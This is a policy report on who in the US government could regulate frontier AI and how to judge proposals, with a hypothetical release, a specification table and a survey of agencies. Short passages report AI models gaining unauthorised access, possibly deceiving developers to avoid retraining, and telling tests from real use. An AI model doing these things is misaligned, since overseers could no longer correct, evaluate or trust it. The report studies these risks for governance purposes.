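# Who in government could regulate advanced AI, and how to judge whether a proposal would help

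## What regulating advanced AI involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The term can also refer to the few companies that build them. These models write software, answer questions across most of the sciences, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Regulating frontier AI means using public authority over how developers build, test, secure and release their models. Developers here are the companies that train the models, not the far larger number that only use them.

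Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, define the frontier of AI by capability and set no fixed threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary shifts as the technology improves. Legislators need a more definite test, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. This test, or trigger, is a measurable fact that brings a company or a model under the rule, such as the computing power used in training or the money spent on research.

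Few companies would meet a sensible criterion for regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that rate the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Having so few companies to oversee makes a regulator's job easier, but each of them is rich and knows far more about its product than the regulator does.

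### The harms

The most straightforward harm that regulation aims to prevent is misuse, in which someone does damage with a model that is working as designed. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks, according to company security analyses that Bengio and colleagues cite. The tools have improved since. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that in April 2026 the developer Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own across the major operating systems. The same ability could help defenders patch vulnerabilities or attackers exploit them.

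AI can cause harm without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, reports that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Cases where nobody had told the models to do this are small-scale losses of control. The possibility that a system could permanently evade its developer is more contested. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite preliminary experiments suggesting that models might deceive their developers to protect their initial goals from further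 training, but they also note a dispute over whether such experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

A stolen model ends up with people who have made no promises about it. In March 2023, someone posted the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Meta's LLaMA on a public forum, about a week after Meta announced it would share them with approved researchers. This was more a leak than a theft, and LLaMA was weak by today's standards, but Meta could not get the weights back.

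Most of the argument about frontier regulation concerns the most extreme of these harms. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large economic damage. Legislators have had to put figures on it, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives California's threshold as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damages. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that could end humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Qiao and colleagues cover both with one definition, as many writers do, but the difference matters to anyone designing a regulator, because a country can hold an inquiry and rewrite the rules after a billion-dollar disaster but not after an existential one.

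### Why well-meaning companies may take too much risk

The people who run these companies mostly say they want AI to be safe. Even if they mean it, they may still take more risk than everyone else would choose.

Part of the reason is that a developer would not bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose, to use invented figures, that delaying a release by two months for more testing would cost a developer $2 billion in sales and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The testing would be worth $10 billion to society, five times its cost. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If this one is worth $100 billion, bankruptcy caps its loss there, so the testing is worth at most $1 billion to its owners, half its cost. Testing is worth more to society than to a developer's owners whenever part of the harm falls on third parties, and Bengio and colleagues expect the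 gap to be widest where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) adds that many frontier developers are start-ups that are spending cash quickly and may go out of business if they grow slowly, which makes them care even less about rare, extreme losses.

An AI developer knows what data went into its model, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests. It also often runs models in-house that are more capable than the ones it sells. Much of this stays private, some of it for good reasons such as security, and outsiders can't check it by rebuilding a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers might pay extra for a careful developer's model, but they won't if they can't tell which developers are careful, so the care earns the developer nothing.

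If one AI company cuts its testing to release sooner, its rivals feel pressure to do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result, in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer and holds roughly the same place in the race as before. No company can fix this alone, because one that slows down may only lose its customers to a less cautious competitor. The companies know about this problem, and OpenAI's own charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

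Competition does not always have this effect, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formally models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In this model, competition generally leads the product-makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider can still spend too little, because other firms and their customers receive part of the value of its spending. Frontier regulation is mainly about the provider, so the finding about product-makers offers limited reassurance. Tsoy is also considering harms such as toxic output and misinformation, which customers can notice and punish, unlike a catastrophe that has never happened.

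Economists call situations like these market failures. A market failure is a reason to look for a remedy, but it does not show that a particular public body would provide one. Regulators also have less information than developers do, and they have their own incentives.

### From statute to court

Regulation involves a series of official acts, which are easiest to see by following one release. Suppose a company called Calder plans to offer a new model, Calder 4, to the public in June.

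Years earlier, a legislature passes a statute. Suppose it covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, and bars the release of a model that poses "an unreasonable risk of catastrophe". It also names an agency to enforce this, lists what the agency may demand, and sets a maximum fine. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. If the legislators forgot to give it access to models that Calder uses in-house and never sells, the agency cannot grant itself that access later.

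The phrase "unreasonable risk" is too vague to apply directly to Calder 4, so the agency writes rules that specify which dangers a developer must test for, what result counts as a failure, and how long before release it must file. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone who sends them, including the companies, and answers the main objections when it issues the final text. This process can take a year or more, and it determines much of the actual policy. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, and a year later Ziosi was still setting out choices for the state's officials, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the companies' safety frameworks should be, and how to triage reports of AI incidents.

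Now the agency gathers information. Calder files its test results in April. The agency's staff read them, ask for any parts that seem missing, and test the model themselves. They find that a determined tester can get round the model's safeguards within a week and obtain useful help with a dangerous virus. If they had found nothing, that would have been only limited evidence that the model was safe. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

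The agency orders Calder to fix the safeguards before releasing the model. Calder's managers think the test was unrealistic and give the model to fifty business customers anyway. The agency fines the company. If the statute caps the fine at $10 million and Calder 4 will earn billions, the company can treat the fine as a fee for releasing the model.

Calder sues. The judge decides whether the statute gave the agency this power, whether the agency followed the required procedure, and whether it had evidence for its reasons, but does not directly decide whether Calder 4 is dangerous. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, federal judges have interpreted ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The judge may also suspend the order during the case. If that happens and the case takes eight months, Calder 4 could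 be on sale throughout and out of date by the end.

Somebody who proposes that "the government should test AI models" has described one step of this.

### Before or after harm, by law or by promise

Calder's regulator acted before anyone came to harm. More often, the law is applied after someone is hurt and sues, and a court makes the responsible party pay, which gives other companies a reason to be careful. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined both approaches. It would have required developers to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the state's attorney general seek money from a developer that caused such a harm by breaching its duties.

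Acting after a harm has a great advantage, because by then everyone knows what went wrong. Acting beforehand means relying on thin evidence, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": early rules may be useless or harmful and hard to remove, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. There is a good case for waiting when the harm would be moderate. That case weakens as the harm grows because, as in the arithmetic above, no court can collect a trillion dollars from a company worth a tenth of that. It fails for existential harm, since it would then be too late to act.

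Another choice is between binding rules and voluntary agreements. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, accurately describes the commitments as morally binding. The companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. However, the government got these promises in months, while a statute and its rules might have taken years.

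The line between voluntary and mandatory oversight is blurry. In June 2026 the administration set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their models. The same month, according to CSIS, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models. When the government has powers like that, a company is not entirely free to decline a voluntary scheme.

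### Capture, preemption and the baseline

A regulator is captured when its decisions shift towards the interests of those it regulates, which can happen without bribery. A regulator of frontier AI needs people who understand the technology, and companies and governments both draw on the same small group of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of Ziosi's writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of the advisers has gone to OpenAI. These moves illustrate how small the field is, but they are not evidence that anyone's judgement has been biased.

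Preemption occurs when a federal law cancels state laws on the same subject. It is express when Congress writes it into the statute, and implied when a court finds that the state law cannot coexist with the federal one. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Whether such a bill adds protection depends on both the requirements it creates and the state laws it would cancel.

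The baseline for that comparison is what would happen without the proposal, given the laws already in force, the lawsuits people could already bring, and informal pressure from officials. Comparing a bill with this baseline can make it look less drastic. For example, one Senate bill would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now. If they are right, the bill would replace approval by arrangement with approval under a statute, with the option of appealing to a court.

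### The United States in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examines models before release under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These agreements are in addition to the White House accord. Binding rules written for frontier developers come from California, New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes these state laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three let a developer meet some of its state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if one is created, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Several bills before Congress would create one. The three that Hashim and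 colleagues consider serious would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

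## Making a proposal specific enough to judge

Unlike the bills before Congress, which at least name a department, many calls to regulate frontier AI don't say who would do it. Since 2023, critics have been asking the people who make these calls which public body would act and what exactly it would do.

### Who made the demand

*Ideas for regulating AI safety* (Marginal Revolution, April 2023), a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, lists policy ideas from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself. The ideas were fairly concrete. One was to control the export of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as what $1 billion could buy. Cowen could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally. He was undecided about four others because he did not know how strict a standard Muehlhauser intended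 or "who exactly is to make the call".

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, asked the question more rudely in a reply to another economist, Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu had written that "we" urgently need to pay more attention to how disruptive innovation could affect democratic institutions, and that this calls for a "proper balance" between policy and democratic input. In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane asked, "Who is this 'we'?" and who decides which balance is proper. Acemoglu was writing about democracy, not extinction, but the question also applies to anyone who writes that "we" must stop dangerous AI.

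James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considered existential risk among other harms in *Rules for Robots*. He wrote that merely demanding "regulation" might draw attention to some issues but gives nobody any steps to take. He added that even more specific proposals, such as a federal AI agency, licences for advanced models or an international inspectorate, often came without details of how they would work or evidence that they would.

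Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is often on the same side, but his complaint is different. Reason quotes him as writing that America had no "National Software Bureau" for the digital revolution "and it does not need a Department of AI now". Thierer is rejecting a body that somebody has already proposed, so he doesn't need to ask for a proposal.

Some people who ask for details are neutral about regulation or support it. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that AI needed something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may be sold in the United States, and an "FDA for AI" then became a popular suggestion. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, complain that people have mostly made the comparison through "vague metaphors". Daniel Carpenter, who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, asks in a separate paper (Carpenter,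 2024) what an FDA-style agency is, and whether any licence or any rule that requires testing would count.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. A government that required the same tests and published the results but could not stop the sale would not meet this definition. The FDA also inspects factories, orders changes to labels, collects reports of side effects and can take a drug off the market after approving it. Someone who asks for an FDA for AI might want all of these powers or only the part about testing.

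The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* makes a similar complaint about people who, like its forecasters, expect AI to match human abilities soon. It says they jump between a Manhattan Project, a CERN for AI and other grand designs without much discussion of how governments would set one up or get out of it afterwards.

Calls for action on AI can still be too vague to judge. In 2026 a large group of economists and technologists, including Tyler Cowen, signed a statement that policymakers and others must act now to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI. In *This is something*, Henderson complains that the signers "don't say" how policymakers should do that.

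### An ideal regulator beside a real company

The critics are asking for more than careful drafting. Developers do not bear all the losses from a disaster, and they are racing one another. An advocate who goes straight from those facts to "so the government should decide" is comparing real companies with a regulator that nobody has described. The imagined regulator has no budget limits, no lobbyists to deal with and no new president who dislikes its work, so it naturally looks better than the companies. The economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" in 1969, and argued that people should compare the real arrangements that are open to them.

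A calculation with invented figures shows how much can depend on this. Suppose developers finish twenty frontier models over some period, and two of them are dangerous. An ideal regulator stops those two and lets the others be released on time. A real regulator, with mediocre tests and an overcautious director, stops one of the two and delays six safe models by four months each. If a dangerous release does $200 billion of damage on average and each delay costs $5 billion, the ideal regulator is worth $400 billion and the real one $170 billion. But if each delay costs $40 billion, the real regulator does $40 billion more harm than good, while the ideal one is still worth $400 billion because it never delays a safe model. Nobody can guess at the figures for a real regulator until a proposal describes that regulator.

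In *AI*, a Cato Institute podcast episode, Cochrane applies the same idea to the economists' statement. He presumes that markets work, so anyone who wants to regulate should document a market failure, show how a rule could fix it, and consider how regulators have failed before. He says nobody has done even the first of these for AI. That is too strong, because bankruptcy caps a developer's losses, which is a market failure. His other two requests are fair, but a proposal can't meet them if it doesn't say which body would regulate.

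### What advocates can say in reply

People can have reason to worry about advanced AI before they can name an agency to regulate it, just as a diagnosis can be right before anyone has designed a treatment. Steven Koonin doubts that governments can restrain frontier development, but in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) he notes that his paper and two others from the Hoover Institution, all written independently, agree that the problem is grave and urgent.

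These writers agree on the problem but on little else. Niall Ferguson wants arms control between the United States and China. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues want a coalition of governments and companies to assess threats and build defences. Koonin would try to make sure that whoever leads in AI does so with some transparency and accountability. Agreeing on the problem is therefore not enough to choose a remedy. "The government should regulate AI" is already a remedy, though a very loosely described one, so its supporters need to do more than show that the problem exists.

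Advocates can also point out that the present arrangement is itself a policy. Without a new law, Calder's chief executive decides whether Calder 4 goes on sale, using evidence that Calder's own staff collected, and members of the public who think the decision reckless have nowhere to appeal. The outside checks on that decision are voluntary federal tests, a few state laws and the chance of a lawsuit. Officials chose parts of this arrangement deliberately. Koonin notes that the June 2026 executive order on sharing models with federal evaluators expressly forbids reading it as authorising mandatory licences.

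Cochrane's own alternative to regulation doesn't answer his question well. He proposes competition, the rule of law, and stronger institutions, including the media and universities, which would "detect and remedy problems as they occur". Which of them would detect that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and what could a university do about it? On the podcast he compares AI with early aviation, where people dealt with the dangers as they came up. That worked because each crash killed a limited number of people, and everyone else could learn from it.

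Still, describing the present arrangement in full doesn't specify the proposed one. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* is a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about extinction from AI. One commenter there granted that regulation often goes wrong but argued that "we have to try", because worlds without it are even more doomed. Someone who believes this has good reason to look for a policy that would lower the risk, but still needs a reason to think the next bill would do so. Another commenter replied that people who think things are that bad should be especially careful not to make them worse.

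I think many legislators would say the best reply is that laws often settle the aim first and the details later, as Calder's imaginary statute did with the words "unreasonable risk". Congress could hardly do otherwise. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which is about the government's own use of AI, points out that building and using such systems involves too many choices for Congress to foresee, much less write rules for in advance. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock turn this approach into a strategy. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they may need, because building them takes years.

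A proposal can leave a detail open if someone is responsible for settling it. If Congress tells the Commerce Department to set a threshold by next June, everyone knows whose job it is and when it is overdue. If an open letter leaves out the threshold, nobody has to set it. Some details are also easier to settle later than others. An agency can work out a testing method after it opens, but it can't add a power that Congress left out. Winter and Bullock seem to see this, since they want the powers and institutions now and leave most of the rules for later.

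### What advocates have proposed

*The Regulatory Option*, a 2022 LessWrong post, proposed "An FDA for Artificial Intelligence" and left out the details on purpose. The writer had concluded that technical work on making AI safe had failed and that humanity's chance of survival was near zero, so the proposal aimed only to buy time by slowing AI progress. The post argued that vague wording and arbitrary powers would help, because regulators who could not tell dangerous research from safe research would tend to stop both. The writer guessed that in at least 5% of possible worlds, a bloated enough bureaucracy would halt progress towards human-level AI indefinitely.

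The post and the comments under it used three names for the agency: the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Agency, the AI Regulatory Bureau and the Federal AI Regulatory Commission. Nobody specified its statute, its budget or what would trigger its involvement. A commenter called Aiyen objected that it would probably also hinder people trying to make AI safe. A reply argued that DeepMind could easily pay for compliance and would barely slow down, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, might find its work illegal. A vague rule is hardest on those who can't afford lawyers, and here they could have been the people working on safety.

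The pause letter of March 2023 was more specific. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter gave a duration and a rough threshold, but it did not explain how to measure power, so a lab planning a new model could not have been sure whether the pause covered it. It also called for new regulatory authorities devoted to AI without naming any. Strange Loop Canon's *A few questions for policymaking in the age of AI* dismissed the pause as "impossible to enforce". That is a fair criticism of the moratorium, which had no enforcer, but less fair to the request to the labs, who could have agreed to it but didn't.

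MIRI went much further in 2025, when its researchers published a full draft of an international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, at a figure written into the text. Large groups of AI chips would have to sit in monitored facilities, and a new international body would check that countries complied. Each country would decide which of its agencies would do the domestic work. The researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

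MIRI's researchers set out how inspectors would check compliance, so critics have specific claims to dispute. Koonin argues that international AI agreements in general give inspectors nothing to inspect. A nuclear programme needs enrichment plants and rare materials, he writes, whereas a data centre training a language model differs only in degree from one modelling the weather, and anyone can buy the chips. MIRI's researchers are betting that governments can track the chips anyway. This is a factual disagreement that engineers and intelligence officers could help resolve. The proposal for a Federal AI Regulatory Commission isn't specific enough to examine in this way.

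The most recent of these proposals is even less specific. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), nineteen other organisations and five individuals, including Malo Bourgon of MIRI, wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They asked for a federal law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also want compulsory independent audits, and they want states to stay free to add their own rules. They do not name an agency, define "advanced" or specify who counts as an independent auditor, and they do not mention a penalty, a deadline or a budget.

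Bourgon signed a letter far vaguer than his own organisation's draft, probably for a good reason. The signers range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, and fewer would have signed if they had first had to agree on an agency. A coalition letter is useful for showing senators how many groups care about a subject. It also rules some things out, as the example below shows.

### Ten entries

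A specification states who would do what and needs about ten entries. Most are self-explanatory, but a few involve a second question that is easy to miss.

The trigger can attach to a model, as in Muehlhauser's export rule, or to a company, as in the Carnegie Endowment proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan, which would cover large developers. The difference matters for a model that a company uses in-house and never sells. The entry for evidence should include who has to prove what, because when the tests are unclear, requiring the agency to show that a model is dangerous will give a different result from requiring the developer to show that it is safe. A decision deadline means little without a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. In an appeal, the important question is often whether the model stays on sale until the court rules.

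Almost anyone would support the statement "Powerful models should be independently tested." The table shows the form filled in for it twice, with invented details.

| Entry | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Body:** who acts? | A new office in the Commerce Department with its own testers | Private audit firms, which developers choose and pay |
| **Legal authority:** what lets them act? | A federal statute that forbids release without approval | A federal statute that requires audits and cancels state AI laws |
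| **Trigger:** what does the rule cover? | Every new model from a developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI, including models for in-house use | Models on public sale that took more than a set amount of computing power to train |
| **Required conduct:** what must the developer do? | Hand over the model and all internal test results before anyone uses it | Publish a summary of an audit |
| **Evidence:** who must show what? | The developer must show that the risk is acceptably low, and the office runs its own tests | The auditor confirms that the developer followed its own safety plan |
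| **Decision deadline:** by when, and what if nobody answers? | 90 days after filing; no answer means no release | One year after release; nobody has to approve anything |
| **Sanction:** what if the developer disobeys? | A ban on release and a fine of up to 10% of yearly revenue | A fine of $1 million for a missing report |
| **Appeal:** where, and what happens meanwhile? | Federal court; the model stays off the market | Federal court; the model stays on the market |
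| **Resources:** who pays, and how much? | Congress, $300 million a year | Developers, through audit fees |
| **Review date:** when does someone reconsider? | The law expires after four years unless Congress renews it | Never |

Both versions fit the sentence, since in each someone outside the company tests a powerful model. Suppose again that Calder wants to release Calder 4 in June. Under version A, it files in March, the government's testers get past the safeguards as before, and nobody can use the model until Calder fixes the safeguards. Under version B, the model goes on sale in June with the safeguards unfixed. The following spring, an audit firm hired by Calder reports that the company followed its own plan.

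Version B would also cancel the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If those laws now require Calder to report serious incidents, and the new statute doesn't replace that duty, version B would protect the public less than passing no new law. A person who wants version A could sensibly campaign against version B, even though both sides endorse the same one-sentence proposal.

The entries also affect one another. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year under version A, and each of the twenty reviews takes four testers three months. An office with ten testers can then finish ten reviews a year. Because no answer means no release, the other ten models stay off the market although nobody has found anything wrong with them. If Congress changed that entry so that no answer meant approval, the same ten models would go on sale untested. Congress could also increase the number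 of unreviewed models by cutting the office's budget, without changing the law's wording. An advocate who specifies everything except the resources hasn't yet said whether the law would be close to a ban or a formality.

Opponents who would reject any regulator can misuse a form like this by continually asking for more details. It is sensible to stop adding details once the remaining blanks no longer matter to the people deciding. If a supporter would back the proposal however an entry is filled in, the agency can fill it in later.

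By this standard, the September letter does fairly well on some points. Its signers could not accept version B, because under it the developer writes the standard and the states lose their laws. But they could accept version A with three hundred testers or ten, in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new body. They are very unlikely to be equally happy with all of these. The most serious omission is the choice of body, because an existing agency already has legal powers, staff, security clearances and political superiors, and a new one starts with none of them.

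## Which parts of government could do the job

No federal agency has a general statutory power to approve or block an AI model. Several agencies have legal powers or skills that would cover part of the job, and officials have already stretched some of those powers to cover more. The White House has its own group, the Super Intelligence Force, but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. It therefore depends on agencies that do.

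### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works more closely with frontier models than any other government office, but it has almost no power over them. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the government's measurement laboratory. According to NIST, it was re-established as CAISI in June 2025, under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, and its official page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name matches a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. This report uses the more familiar name, CAISI.

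CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

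All of this is voluntary. If Calder refused to hand over Calder 4, CAISI could not demand it, and if CAISI found that the model helped with a dangerous virus, it could only tell people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen. CAISI cannot count on being able to tell the public either, because in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. NIST does host an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that month, so the restriction seems to matter most for American models.

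CAISI answers to the president through the head of NIST and the commerce secretary, and no statute protects its duties. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The publication Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might get test results to decision-makers sooner, but it would also put the testers closer to people with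 a political interest in the results.

CAISI's advantages are its staff, who include Paul Christiano, formerly head of model alignment at OpenAI, and the trust of companies that already share unreleased models with it. But besides being weak, it has a mixed mission. NIST says CAISI's tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. An office that promotes an industry abroad may find it awkward to report that the industry's best product is dangerous. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department for a similar reason, since the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth.

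### The export-control bureau

The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, decides which American goods, software and technology need an export licence. Its powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. Frontier developers have foreign engineers and customers, so an export rule can disrupt their whole business. The June 2026 controls on foreign access led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal.

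The bureau can act quickly. It can notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first consulting the public, and a company that ignores the letter risks large fines and criminal prosecution. Congress also exempted most of the bureau's decisions from the ordinary statute on administrative procedure, including the part that lets people challenge an agency in court. Calder's lawyers might delay an ordinary regulator for eight months, but they would have far fewer grounds to challenge the bureau.

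But the law is about what reaches foreigners, so it wouldn't cover an American in Ohio who used Calder 4 to design a virus. The regulations also generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain, so they may not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, even though this is the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. The bureau wrote a rule in January 2025 to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply.

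The bureau's specialists know about chips, missiles and smuggling, but they would need someone else to tell them whether a language model is dangerous. CAISI, which is also in the Commerce Department, could have done so in June. It appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before the government blocked it, but no rule required the bureau to use its findings. Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence and that the outcome came from a struggle among the president's advisers.

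### The security agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks. It is part of the Pentagon and also answers to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, whom President Trump made his AI czar in October, according to Reuters. It has no power to approve a commercial product or to make an American company hand over a model.

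The NSA has secret knowledge that bears on the tests. Suppose Calder 4 finds a way into a common make of router. An outside tester can confirm that the method works, but the NSA may know whether Chinese hackers already use it, which affects how much harm the model would add. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings, but its official task is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so someone with access to secrets has to help with the rest.

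The NSA has a conflict of interest, however. It breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so a model that is good at finding security flaws would be useful to it. It might prefer that a developer keep this ability and quietly share it with the agency, even if the public would be safer with the ability removed. Outsiders would struggle to find out about such an arrangement. The agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans for years, under the supervision of a secret court and congressional committees, before Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013 and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

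The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Only people who know how to build a bomb can tell whether a model's instructions for one would work, and they can't give the correct answers to a private tester. The labs also have some of the world's largest supercomputers and study biological threats. The department has no legal power over most AI models, but it does have power over nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. In principle that could include text that a model writes. The government relied on this theory in 1979, when it got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other people published similar information.

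The Energy Department is also a business partner of the AI companies, and Transformer notes that the department has a supercomputing agreement with them. One of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until critics persuaded Congress that no single agency should do both. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Making the Energy Department the regulator of AI would again combine promotion and regulation in one agency, but using its laboratories to test AI would not.

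### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any business for "unfair or deceptive" practices. Unlike CAISI, it can compel a company to hand over documents. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal by Verma, Salha and other student fellows at Dartmouth, describes the FTC as the main federal enforcer against AI harms in commercial markets, with authority limited to consumer protection and competition.

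The ban on "deceptive" practices may give voluntary commitments some force. If Calder publicly promises to test every model for biological dangers and then skips the tests, the FTC could argue that the company misled its customers. But this also gives developers a reason not to make such promises, since a developer that never promised to test has deceived nobody. A practice is "unfair" if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. That standard fits a chatbot that harms its users better than a model that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic.

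The commission mostly acts after the fact. It can usually seek fines only when a company breaks an order the commission has already obtained against it. Its staff, who are lawyers and economists with some technologists, know a great deal about false advertising and mergers but little about testing AI models for dangerous biological capabilities. It would be a reasonable choice to enforce rules that someone else wrote.

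### State governments

States have the broadest legal power on this list because a state legislature, unlike Congress, doesn't need a specific grant of authority in the Constitution to protect public safety. California, for example, has used this power to require large frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Many of the companies have their headquarters in California, and a developer that changes its practices for the state will usually change them everywhere.

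Voters elect most state attorneys general, and the president can't dismiss any of them. This is a major advantage to anyone who worries that a federal regulator might favour the president's friends. But state officials have no routine access to classified threat reports, can't negotiate with foreign governments, and have no testing laboratory comparable to CAISI. Congress can also override state laws.

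Verma and colleagues argue that overlapping state rules fragment the regulation of companies that operate nationwide. Their examples include Colorado's law on AI in hiring and housing, which the state amended and delayed, and Illinois's rules on video interviews. These laws govern uses of AI and affect far more companies than the few statutes written for frontier developers do. The fragmentation objection is weaker for the frontier statutes, at least while states continue to require much the same documents.

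### A new agency

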